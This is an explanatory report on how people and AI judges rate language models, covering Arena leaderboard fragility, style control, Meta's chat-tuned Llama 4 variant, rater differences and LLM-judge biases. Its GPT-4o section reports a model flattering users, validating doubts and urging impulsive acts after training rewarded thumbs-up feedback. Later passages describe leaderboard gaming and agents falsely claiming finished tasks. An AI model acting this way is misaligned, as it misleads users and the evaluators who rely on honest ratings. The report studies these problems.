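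Surprising defeats lower a score more than ordinary ones. If the formula gave a model a 90 per cent chance of winning a match it lost, removing that defeat takes away 0.9 expected wins but no actual wins. The model's score then has to rise until its expected wins equal its actual wins again. Removing a defeat by an equally strong opponent takes away only 0.5 expected wins.

Still, removing two such defeats would raise the score of a model with 5,000 battles against typical opponents by only about a third of a point. The two models must have been practically tied, which is unsurprising, as both were previews of GPT-4 Turbo released a few months apart. In November 2026 they were still next to each other, ranked 283rd and 284th.

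The researchers also removed votes at random, which is closer to what happens when a different set of people visits the site. When they removed a random 1 per cent of the old text data, about 575 votes, the same model stayed in first place in 77 of 100 trials. In the other rankings they tested, including those for web design, image understanding and search, the leader stayed first in every random trial, and only a targeted removal of votes could displace it.

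The Chatbot Arena result was somewhat less fragile when confidence intervals were taken into account, but removing 29 votes was still enough to change which models shared first place.

The MT-bench ranking was much more robust. MT-bench has 80 prepared questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and writing. Experts judged the answers. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.74 per cent, before Claude-v1 replaced GPT-4 at the top. They suggest that the expert judges and the carefully written questions explain the difference.

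Their other results show that the judges' expertise cannot fully explain why MT-bench is so much more robust than Chatbot Arena. When language models judged both, changing the winner required removing 1.67 per cent of the verdicts from MT-bench but only 0.018 per cent from Chatbot Arena.

MT-bench also compared only six models, so each took part in about a third of the votes. In a large arena, most votes involve neither of the top two models, so a percentage of all votes makes the ranking look more fragile than a percentage of those two models' own battles would. This accounts for part of the difference. The size of the gap between the top two models probably accounts for much of the rest, since Huang and colleagues found that rankings tended to be fragile when the gap was small.

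The researchers applied the same method to 109,892 games from the American professional basketball league, which has no voters, and found that removing 17 games, or 0.016 per cent, changed the top team. A fragile first place can simply mean that two contestants are about equally good, and does not show that the judges were careless.

Careless votes can affect both scores and rankings. If a tenth of voters choose at random, a 60 per cent preference for A shrinks to 59 per cent and A's 70-point lead to 63. In a study cited by Huang and colleagues, Wenting Zhao, Alexander Rush and Tanya Goyal replaced 10 per cent of votes with random ones and found that two models could move by up to five places. Deliberate manipulation takes fewer votes. Huang and colleagues also cite Rui Min and colleagues, who found that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the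 ranking.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

Arena tries to correct for one known influence on voters, the style of an answer. The correction, called style control, adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length and in formatting, such as headings and lists:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A − S)/400))

Here S = b₁ × (difference in length) + b₂ × (difference in formatting), where each difference is A's value minus B's. The computer estimates b₁ and b₂ from the votes along with the scores. If voters tend to choose longer answers, b₁ will be positive, and S rather than R will account for part of the success of a model that wins with long answers.

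For example, suppose voters prefer A to B 57 per cent of the time and A usually writes more. Without style control, A leads by 49 points. Style control can use the battles in which A wrote no more than its opponent. If A won just as often in those, length does not explain its success and A keeps its lead. If A won only half of them, the method attributes A's lead to length, and A and B end up with about the same score.

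This depends on A's answers varying in length. If A always wrote 300 words and B always wrote 100, Arena could not tell from their battles whether voters liked A or liked long answers, and would have to estimate the effect of length from other models. A trait shared by all of a model's answers, such as a warm tone, would become part of its score even if Arena tried to measure it, unless the trait varied among other models' answers.

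Style control can correct only for influences that it measures. Arena later studied sentiment separately because newer models seemed more emotionally expressive, and developed a similar correction for it. Voters may also respond to flattery, confidence or humour, each of which would need its own measurement. The persona prompt in the San Diego imitation games showed how much a model's manner can affect judges.

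The correction can also remove too much. A longer answer may be better because it includes a necessary warning or a step that the shorter one omits. The regression measures how strongly voters favour length, but cannot separate a taste for padding from a sensible preference for complete answers. The adjusted score therefore estimates which model voters would choose if both wrote at the same length and with the same formatting, not which model is better to use.

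Arena uses the same technique to correct for other influences on votes. When it began counting votes from converted one-model chats in May 2026, it found that these voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, perhaps because a similar style fitted the conversation better. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. These corrections are easier to defend than the one for length, because the side of the screen has nothing to do with the quality of an answer.

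All these terms describe an average voter. If lay voters like long answers and experts dislike them, a single b₁ will fall between their preferences. The adjustment will then be too small for one group and in the wrong direction for the other, and a change in the mix of voters will still change the scores.

### Rankings for expert prompts

Arena also publishes separate rankings for different kinds of prompt. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, describes an early one. Prompts were selected by seven criteria, including specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy, and this changed some models' positions. These criteria applied only to the prompts, so the category could still include votes from people who asked a hard question but could not judge the answer.

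In November 2025 Arena launched an expert ranking. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* describes it as using only the hardest prompts from expert users, and compares it with the general ranking for 139 models, with style control applied to both. In Arena's example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were nearly level on general prompts but far apart on expert ones.

| | General prompts | Expert prompts |
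|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,460 | 1,545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | 1,440 |
| Opus 4.5's lead | −5 | 105 |
| Opus 4.5's expected share of votes against Grok 4.1 | 49% | 65% |

This is a real case of the pattern in the invented example. Mixing one expert vote with every nine general votes would have been enough to put Opus 4.5 about 6 points ahead. Arena had already adjusted both rankings for length and formatting, so differences in length or formatting are unlikely to explain the reversal.

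Among the other models, those that work through a problem before answering scored a median of 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while the rest scored 9 points lower. GPT-4.5, which San Diego judges had often taken for a person, scored 17 points lower, and versions of GPT-4o scored 29 to 39 points lower. Holding a good conversation may well be a different skill from answering difficult questions.

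Arena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. Its figures cannot confirm this, because the person who writes a prompt also votes on the answers, so the expert ranking changes both the questions and the judges. Opus 4.5 may have been better at hard problems in ways any voter would have noticed. Or the two models' answers may have differed just as much on ordinary prompts, but most voters did not notice. To tell which is right, Arena would have to show lay voters the answers to expert prompts and compare their votes with the experts'.

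## Llama 4 and GPT-4o, April 2025: models tuned to what raters liked

In April 2025, Meta and OpenAI each relied on evidence that people liked a model. Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with the Chatbot Arena score of a chattier version that it did not release. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that test users had liked, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

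### The Maverick that voters saw

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 for anyone to download. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reprinted in *Llama 4*, Meta reported a score of 1,417 on the Arena for "an experimental chat version" of the model. That version ranked second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but people could not download it.

According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions at the time, and Meta had correctly labelled its version experimental. But Meta had not pointed out that the score did not apply to the downloadable model. When journalists asked, Meta replied that the version was optimised for chat and that the company was experimenting with many variants.

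Arena responded on 8 April. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, it described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and criticised Meta for not making this clearer. It also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and promised to rank the downloadable version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the downloadable version was in 32nd place by 12 April.

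The published battles showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. A reply from another Meta test model illustrates how chatty such answers can be. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) asked unnamed models on the Arena who they were. One of Meta's models answered, in full, "Llama, trained by Meta." Another, code-named spider, began with "A refreshingly direct question!", gave its name and maker, and added "That's it. No fluff." before continuing for more than 100 words about its name, training text and the computing power behind it. The paper does not establish whether spider was related to the version that came second.

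Voters probably did prefer the experimental version, since a drop of thirty places is unlikely to be luck. The reason is unclear from the drop alone, because the two versions may have differed in accuracy as well as in manner.

### Choosing the best of 27 versions

Meta tested many unnamed versions before releasing Llama 4. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles with a script that asked the models to identify themselves. They found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon on the main ranking. According to their NeurIPS paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Meta then made a single model public, and it ranked second.

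A model's answer about its identity is not always reliable. Some of Arena's own test models answered that they were ChatGPT, and a model that another company had built on Llama might have given Llama as its name. But Arena's reply to the paper did not dispute the count. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models on the Arena.

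Testing many versions can raise a published score even if none is better than the rest. A score depends partly on luck because it comes from a limited number of votes. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, its standard error is about 347/√3,000, or 6.3 points. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies of one model, their scores would scatter around the same true value. The highest would on average be about two standard errors, or 13 points, too high, so publishing only that score would make the model look better than it was even if every voter had been honest.

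In practice the versions usually differ, and when they do, much of the winner's lead is real. The second column below assumes that their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| | 27 identical versions | 27 differing versions |
|---|---|---|
| Best measured score, compared with the average version | +13 points | +42 points |
| Part of the lead that is luck | 13 points | 4 points |
| Part of the lead that new votes would confirm | 0 | 38 points |

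### Eleven points or a hundred

Arena and its critics gave very different figures for this effect, mainly because they measured different things. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points from picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it explained that it had simulated identical submissions, starting from real Arena data, so its figure covers only luck. For the same case, Singh and colleagues calculated 17.7 points, using an approximation that overestimates the gain. A more exact calculation gives about 14, so the two sides nearly agree on how much luck contributes.

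The critics' larger figures include real differences between versions. In their simulation, the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points above the average one, though the paper's summary still gives 100 points for 10 versions. Arena correctly objected that the result depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions differed. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 from 10 versions requires about 65. Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not check which assumption was closer.

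They also ran a small experiment, submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models to the Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, since chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. But the noise still helps a developer who can publish the higher score and discard the lower one.

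Arena also argued in its defence that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that any luck in the winner's score disappears as new votes arrive. New votes remove that luck only gradually. If the original 3,000 votes stay in the calculation, an 11-point bonus falls to about 7 points after 2,000 new votes and to 1 point after 30,000.

New votes cannot correct for voters' taste, however, because they come from the same kind of voters. If one of 27 versions happens to have the style voters like best, more votes will confirm its lead.

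Developers can also train a model on Arena data. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. They compared each version with one of Meta's older models on 500 difficult prompts from the site, and also tested each on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Training data from the Arena | Wins on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
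|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena pointed out that a language model had judged the responses to the 500 prompts, so the experiment did not measure a gain with human voters. The objection is fair, but the results still show that a model can score much higher with a particular judge without improving on a test that has an answer key.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

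OpenAI's raters were people using ChatGPT. The company released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. Its first account of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, described the new model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, added that the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

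OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to ChatGPT's answers. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

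An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could have this effect. Suppose someone asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.6 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback makes up 20 per cent of the total reward, the frank answer wins by 0.68 to 0.66. At 30 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.67.

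Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of the model generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. In these tests OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and how much people use the model. But some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and had to decide whether to hold back a popular update because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

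By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that GPT-4o was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Why users and testers disagreed

The users and the expert testers judged different things. A user who presses thumbs-up is rating one answer to their own question, usually straight away. Someone who has just read that their business plan is brilliant has little reason to complain, and may not discover for months that the plan was bad. The expert testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written guidelines for its models, which discourage sycophancy. They had no answer key, but the guidelines gave them a standard other than whether they enjoyed the answer.

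The expert testers had doubts about the model, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, notes that it can be hard to identify what is wrong with a model and that it feels risky to rely on such impressions. OpenAI does not report how many testers had doubts, or how often similar doubts about earlier models proved unfounded. Without those numbers, readers cannot tell whether the testers were more sensitive to bad behaviour than the users or just more suspicious of anything new.

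Not all laypeople liked the update either. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback when it decided to withdraw the update. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been between people's quick ratings of single answers and their opinion of the model after a few days.

### A winning character and a pleasant manner

Both cases resemble contest entries that succeeded because their developers gave them a suitable character, such as Eugene Goostman, a chatbot presented as a boy from Odessa. The closest parallel is the San Diego persona, which Jones and Bergen chose because it did best in a pilot study, much as a developer can test several versions of a model on the Arena and pick the one that scores highest.

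The comparison fails because the contests and the Arena reward different things. A judge who takes a persona for a human is wrong by the answer key, whereas a voter may have good reason to prefer the friendlier of two answers. A patient tone can encourage a nervous student to ask another question, and headings can make a long answer easier to use. Arena has defended testing before release on these grounds, and The Decoder quotes its view that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is positive.

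This defence is strongest when a model's manner does not affect the substance of its answers. An emoticon after a correct answer does little harm, but praising a bad plan is bad advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as ones that may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable" without giving better answers. A thumbs-up or a vote cannot separate the two cases, because users give the same rating whether they value a kind explanation or have been misled by flattery.

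The defence also assumes that people can use the model they voted for. If Meta had released the experimental Maverick, its score would have reasonably reflected what Arena's voters preferred, apart from any luck in choosing it. Meta released a different model, so the score misled even people who shared those voters' tastes.

### Changes to the rules

On 27 May 2025, LMArena (2025), later renamed Arena, published a new policy that explicitly allowed every developer to test several versions before release. If more than ten versions had been in testing at once, Arena would mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. In September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for any model that it had tested anonymously before release, regardless of the number of versions.

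Arena's policy as of late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also addresses what happened with Llama 4. A developer that wants a ranking score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the score of every version it tested, and suggested limiting each developer to three versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. It still allows several versions, as capacity permits, and sends private test results only to the developer. A developer can therefore still choose the version that voters like best, as long as it releases that version.

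Arena has also begun to measure things other than preference. Since June 2026 it has ranked AI agents partly by what happens during real tasks, such as whether users download the files an agent makes or express disapproval. In October 2026 it added an Alignment Index, which measures failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task. These measures can reward the wrong thing too. Until September 2026, Arena's score for how well an agent responds to correction gave no credit to agents that hadn't needed correcting.

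OpenAI promised in May 2025 to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to its expert testers' impressions. It also promised to block a release over problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty, even if users in an A/B test liked the model. It did not say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly, to outweigh a good result with users.

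## The same answers put before different raters

OpenAI's users and expert testers disagreed about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but they had different conversations with it and looked for different things. To isolate the rater's influence, several research groups in 2025 and 2026 showed the same text to different people, or changed only what people believed about its author.

### Trained writers and general readers

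Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had two groups judge the same pairs of literary passages: 28 writers from leading US master's programmes in creative writing, and 516 graduates without that training, recruited through Prolific. Each pair had one passage by a trained writer and one by an AI model, both imitating the same well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang, in up to 450 words. Without knowing which was which, readers picked the better-written passage or, in separate trials, the closer imitation.

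The researchers first gave the models a prompt with 20 samples of the author's writing. They then trained 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on one author's complete works.

| | Trained readers who chose the AI passage | General readers who chose the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, style | 29% | 51% |
| Models trained on the author, quality | 58% | 70% |
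| Models trained on the author, style | 74% | 80% |

The paper reports the first two rows as odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger. The ratio for trained readers on quality was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for the human passage. Those readers chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. With only two passages to choose from, each of these odds is the inverse of the other, so dividing them squares the preference.

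When the models had only a prompt, the two groups of readers preferred opposite sides on quality. The result would have been a tie if trained readers had cast about a quarter of the votes, much as in the invented example of lay and expert voters on the Arena. Only the readers changed here, unlike in Arena's expert ranking.

Trained readers also agreed with each other more. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For the quality of the prompted passages, it was 0.41 among trained readers and 0.08 among general readers. This does not prove the trained readers were right. They had written the human passages, and although nobody judged their own work, they may have shared a taste that such courses teach.

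Trained readers may also have noticed which passages came from a machine. They were less likely to choose a passage if Pangram, a commercial detector, rated it as probably AI-written, while general readers' choices hardly varied with the rating. Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the passages from prompted models but only 3 per cent of those from specially trained models, and trained readers preferred these passages to the human ones. The trained readers may dislike the clichés that help give AI text away, or they may have recognised the prompted passages as AI and marked them down for it.

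### Editors who recognised AI text

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine freelancers to read non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words and say whether a person or a model had written each one. The researchers knew the correct answers. Five of the freelancers often used language models for writing or editing, and the other four rarely or never did.

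On the first 60 articles, the frequent users correctly identified 92.7 per cent of the AI articles and mislabelled 4 per cent of the human ones as AI. The others identified 56.7 per cent and mislabelled 51.7 per cent. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.2 for the frequent users and 0.1 for the others, who were nearly as confident in their answers.

The frequent users then judged 240 more articles. Across all 300, their majority verdict was wrong about one. It was right about all 60 in the last batch, for which the researchers had given OpenAI's o1-Pro a guide to the clues these readers used and told it to avoid them.

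Raters who often used language models knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the other raters suspected any fancy word. People made more grammatical mistakes than the models, but the other raters expected the opposite.

The sample was tiny and not random. One of the first five people the researchers tested did almost perfectly, so they recruited four more with similar backgrounds. The skill also did not always carry over from one model to another. One of the five caught every article by Anthropic's Claude, but only 16.7 per cent of o1-Pro's ordinary articles and none of its disguised ones. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, much as the Finnish judges did with colloquial language.

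### Whether feedback makes the difference

In the imitation games, neither the Boston spectators who claimed expertise nor the frequent chatbot users in San Diego showed such an advantage, and the specialists at Reading made several mistakes.

Russell and colleagues did not tell their readers which answers were right, so feedback during the study cannot explain the result. But people who edit AI text for a living see many passages whose source they already know, which may train them much as feedback would. The Boston spectators and Reading judges probably had much less practice of this kind.

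Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of feedback in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*. They showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, each passage about 100 words long, and asked which one in each pair was written by a human and which by GPT-4o. A randomly chosen half learned after each pair whether they were right. This group averaged 65.1 per cent correct and improved as the test went on, while the rest averaged 55.4 per cent.

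Without feedback, people tended to think a human had written the passage they found easier to read. Their accuracy was lowest, below 50 per cent, when they were most confident. Feedback reduced the reliance on readability and largely corrected the overconfidence. How often people used AI made no difference in either group.

General advice seems to help less. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a short lesson before the test raised accuracy in detecting GPT-3's text only to about 55 per cent. The Czech participants, by contrast, could discover in each trial that a clue they relied on was wrong.

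Feedback therefore probably explains part of the contrast. But the Czech participants who received it still scored far below the roughly 94 per cent that Russell's frequent users achieved on their first batch. Seventeen pairs offer little practice, and a full article contains more clues than a 100-word passage or the few short messages in a San Diego game. The kind of experience may matter too, since regular chatbot users know how a model normally answers them, and that may not help much when it plays a teenager who uses slang. The Czech study also covered a single session with one model, so its results don't establish how long the improvement lasts or whether it carries over to another model.

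### Rankings by age, politics and ethnicity

Prolific, the company that recruited participants for many of these experiments, also runs a model ranking called HUMAINE. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report its results in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, which covers 28 models, judged by 23,404 people in the United States and Britain. Each person chose a topic, sent at least three messages to two unnamed models at once, and then said which model was better. The researchers recruited participants from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics.

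Age affected the rankings most. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, came first among older people in both countries.

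Some of this movement must be chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the groups were similar in size, so chance should have affected all three traits about equally. The larger shifts for age are therefore probably real.

It is less clear that they reflect taste. People chose their own topics, so they did not all judge the same text, and older people may have preferred different models because they asked about different things. Whatever the reason, a leaderboard whose voters are younger than the public will tend to favour models like Magistral.

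Participants also rated particular qualities, and called 65 per cent of comparisons a tie on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10 per cent a tie overall. In most comparisons, they evidently chose a winner without finding either model more trustworthy.

### Changing only the label

People's judgements can also change when they learn, or think they know, who wrote a text. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, took 30 exercises in English translation from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one small incident on a bus in 99 ways, and had GPT-4 write its own versions. 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better matched each style. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels and some saw the labels swapped.

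| | People who chose GPT-4's version | AI judges that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI judges' by 34.3. With correct labels, GPT-4 went from leading by 37 points among people to trailing by 15 on the Bradley–Terry scale. But the human label named Queneau, so some people may have been favouring a famous author rather than humans in general. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with plain labels and found a similar effect, but only for the AI judges.

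One exercise banned the letter "e", a rule that anyone could check, and GPT-4 broke it nine times. Swapping the labels raised the share of AI judges that chose GPT-4's version from 29 to 64 per cent. Among human judges the share fell from 39 to 18 per cent, although only about 30 people judged the texts under each labelling.

The preference for human authors extends beyond Queneau. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped. Particle.news' *Studies Find AI Matches Average Creativity but Trails Top Humans* puts the average drop at 6.2 per cent. The experiments cover only creative writing, and Michigan Ross, a business school, notes that people react differently to AI in other fields.

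Ratings may also exaggerate how much people care whether AI wrote a text. In an experiment with 654 people, Martin Abel found that readers rated a short story lower when it was labeled as AI-written, but spent as long reading it and would pay as much to finish it.

### What anonymity removes and what remains

Every answer on the Arena comes from an AI, so a preference for human authors is not a problem there. Hiding the models' names guards against a preference for one company's models, and Singh and colleagues note that the Arena also discards votes in which a model reveals its identity.

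*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that the text of an answer can be enough to identify the model that wrote it, even if the answer doesn't name the model. A voter who uses one chatbot every day may recognise its tone and choose it out of loyalty or habit.

Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing* describes nine studies in which 6,282 people received AI-written replies about emotional situations, labelled as coming from a human or an AI. People found the replies more empathic when the label said human. But they gave lower ratings even to human-labelled replies if they suspected that an AI had helped, according to the abstract of *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025). Participants formed this suspicion themselves, so those who suspected AI may have differed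 from the others in other ways.

Voters also come to expect more over time, even when the models are anonymous. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines 1,260,967 Arena votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of unchanged models. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent.

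The same voters became harsher, and newcomers started out harsher than earlier newcomers had. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. In signal detection terms, their criterion for an acceptable answer rose, but their ability to tell the two models apart stayed about the same.

A model's lead can shrink even when raters prefer it as strongly as before, if the leaderboard counts "both are bad" as half a win for each side, as Chen and colleagues did when they rated the models. Suppose the stronger model always wins 70 per cent of the votes that pick a winner. If the votes that pick no winner rise from 20 to 30 per cent of all votes, its share of wins, including half-wins, falls from 66 to 64 per cent and its lead falls from 115 to 100 rating points.

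The voters wrote new prompts throughout, and Chen and colleagues had no record of the text. Adjusting for language, subject and estimated difficulty barely changed the trend, but the prompts may have become harder in ways these measures missed.

The researchers also found a partial remedy. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A leaderboard can therefore correct for changing standards if it keeps some old models in the contest.

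### How a language model grades two answers

A language model can replace human voters. It receives the question, both answers and instructions for comparing them, and outputs a verdict. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early finding that strong AI judges agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time on general chat.

AI judges often favour whichever answer comes first. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) describes a common precaution, which is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times. Under this rule, a judge that always picked the first answer would award no wins.

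Swapping the order of the answers does not correct for bias caused by their length. AI judges tend to give longer answers higher scores even when the extra text adds nothing, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026). *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that can also handle images and found them even more susceptible to length than to order.

Judges may also favour their own answers or those of related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that this is harder to measure because the judge or a related model may have written the better answer. In an invented example, a GPT model prefers GPT's answers to Claude's 60 per cent of the time. If judges from unrelated companies prefer them 56 per cent of the time, only the difference of about 4 percentage points looks like favouritism. The cause may be familiarity more than loyalty, since *Fairness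 or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges prefer text they find predictable, whoever wrote it.

### Agreement with experts, and with which experts

Researchers usually check an AI judge by comparing its judgments with people's. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. In *PRBench* (2025), experts and models marked answers to 101 professional tasks against a checklist. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five people and GPT-5.5 compared the two research reports in each of 10 pairs.

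| Study | Measure | AI judge with an expert | Expert with another expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InsightPro* (GPT-6 Astra) | Correlation | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| *PRBench* (GPT-4.1) | Kappa | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| *The Alien Space of Science* (GPT-5.5) | Same choice | 68% | 58% |

By this measure, the AI judges were about as good as one more expert. But the samples of experts or items were small, and weaker models did worse. In *InsightPro*, the correlation for Qwen3.8-27B was only 0.43.

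Agreeing with experts as much as they agree with each other is also a modest standard when the experts often disagree. If each expert's score combines a shared view with independent noise, and two experts correlate at 0.57, then a judge whose scores matched the shared view exactly would correlate with each expert at √0.57, or about 0.75. GPT-6 Astra's 0.59 is well below that.

AI judges have done poorly in some comparisons with human raters. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had three language models take the exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Another model graded their answers, and its grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners, one of whom warned that an answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The models are now old, and a newer judge might do better.

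An AI judge's apparent quality also depends on whose ratings researchers compare it with. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two models with experts and crowd workers who had rated the same summaries. On consistency, Gemma 3's agreement with the experts was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but its agreement with the crowd was about −0.32. Researchers with only the crowd's ratings would have rejected a judge that the experts' ratings supported. On fluency, however, neither the models nor the crowd agreed with the experts.

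Even the choice of experts can be contentious. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental health experts disagreed about AI safety because they held different clinical philosophies, a disagreement that averaging their scores cannot resolve. A developer who trains or selects a judge to match one clinical school will get that school's ranking.

AI judges also react to what they believe about an author, as the swapped labels showed. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), every AI reviewer rated papers lower when told that the author was an AI, though none rated them significantly lower for AI help with writing, code or research. Hiding the author's identity from AI judges is therefore at least as important as hiding it from people.

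Unlike Arena's voters, whose standards rise over time, an AI judge keeps the same standards if its version and instructions stay fixed, so it can compare this year's answers with last year's. But its biases also stay fixed, and a developer can learn to exploit them, as Singh and colleagues showed by training a small model on Arena data. Replacing the judge with a newer model may correct some of those biases, but it can also change how the same answers rank.
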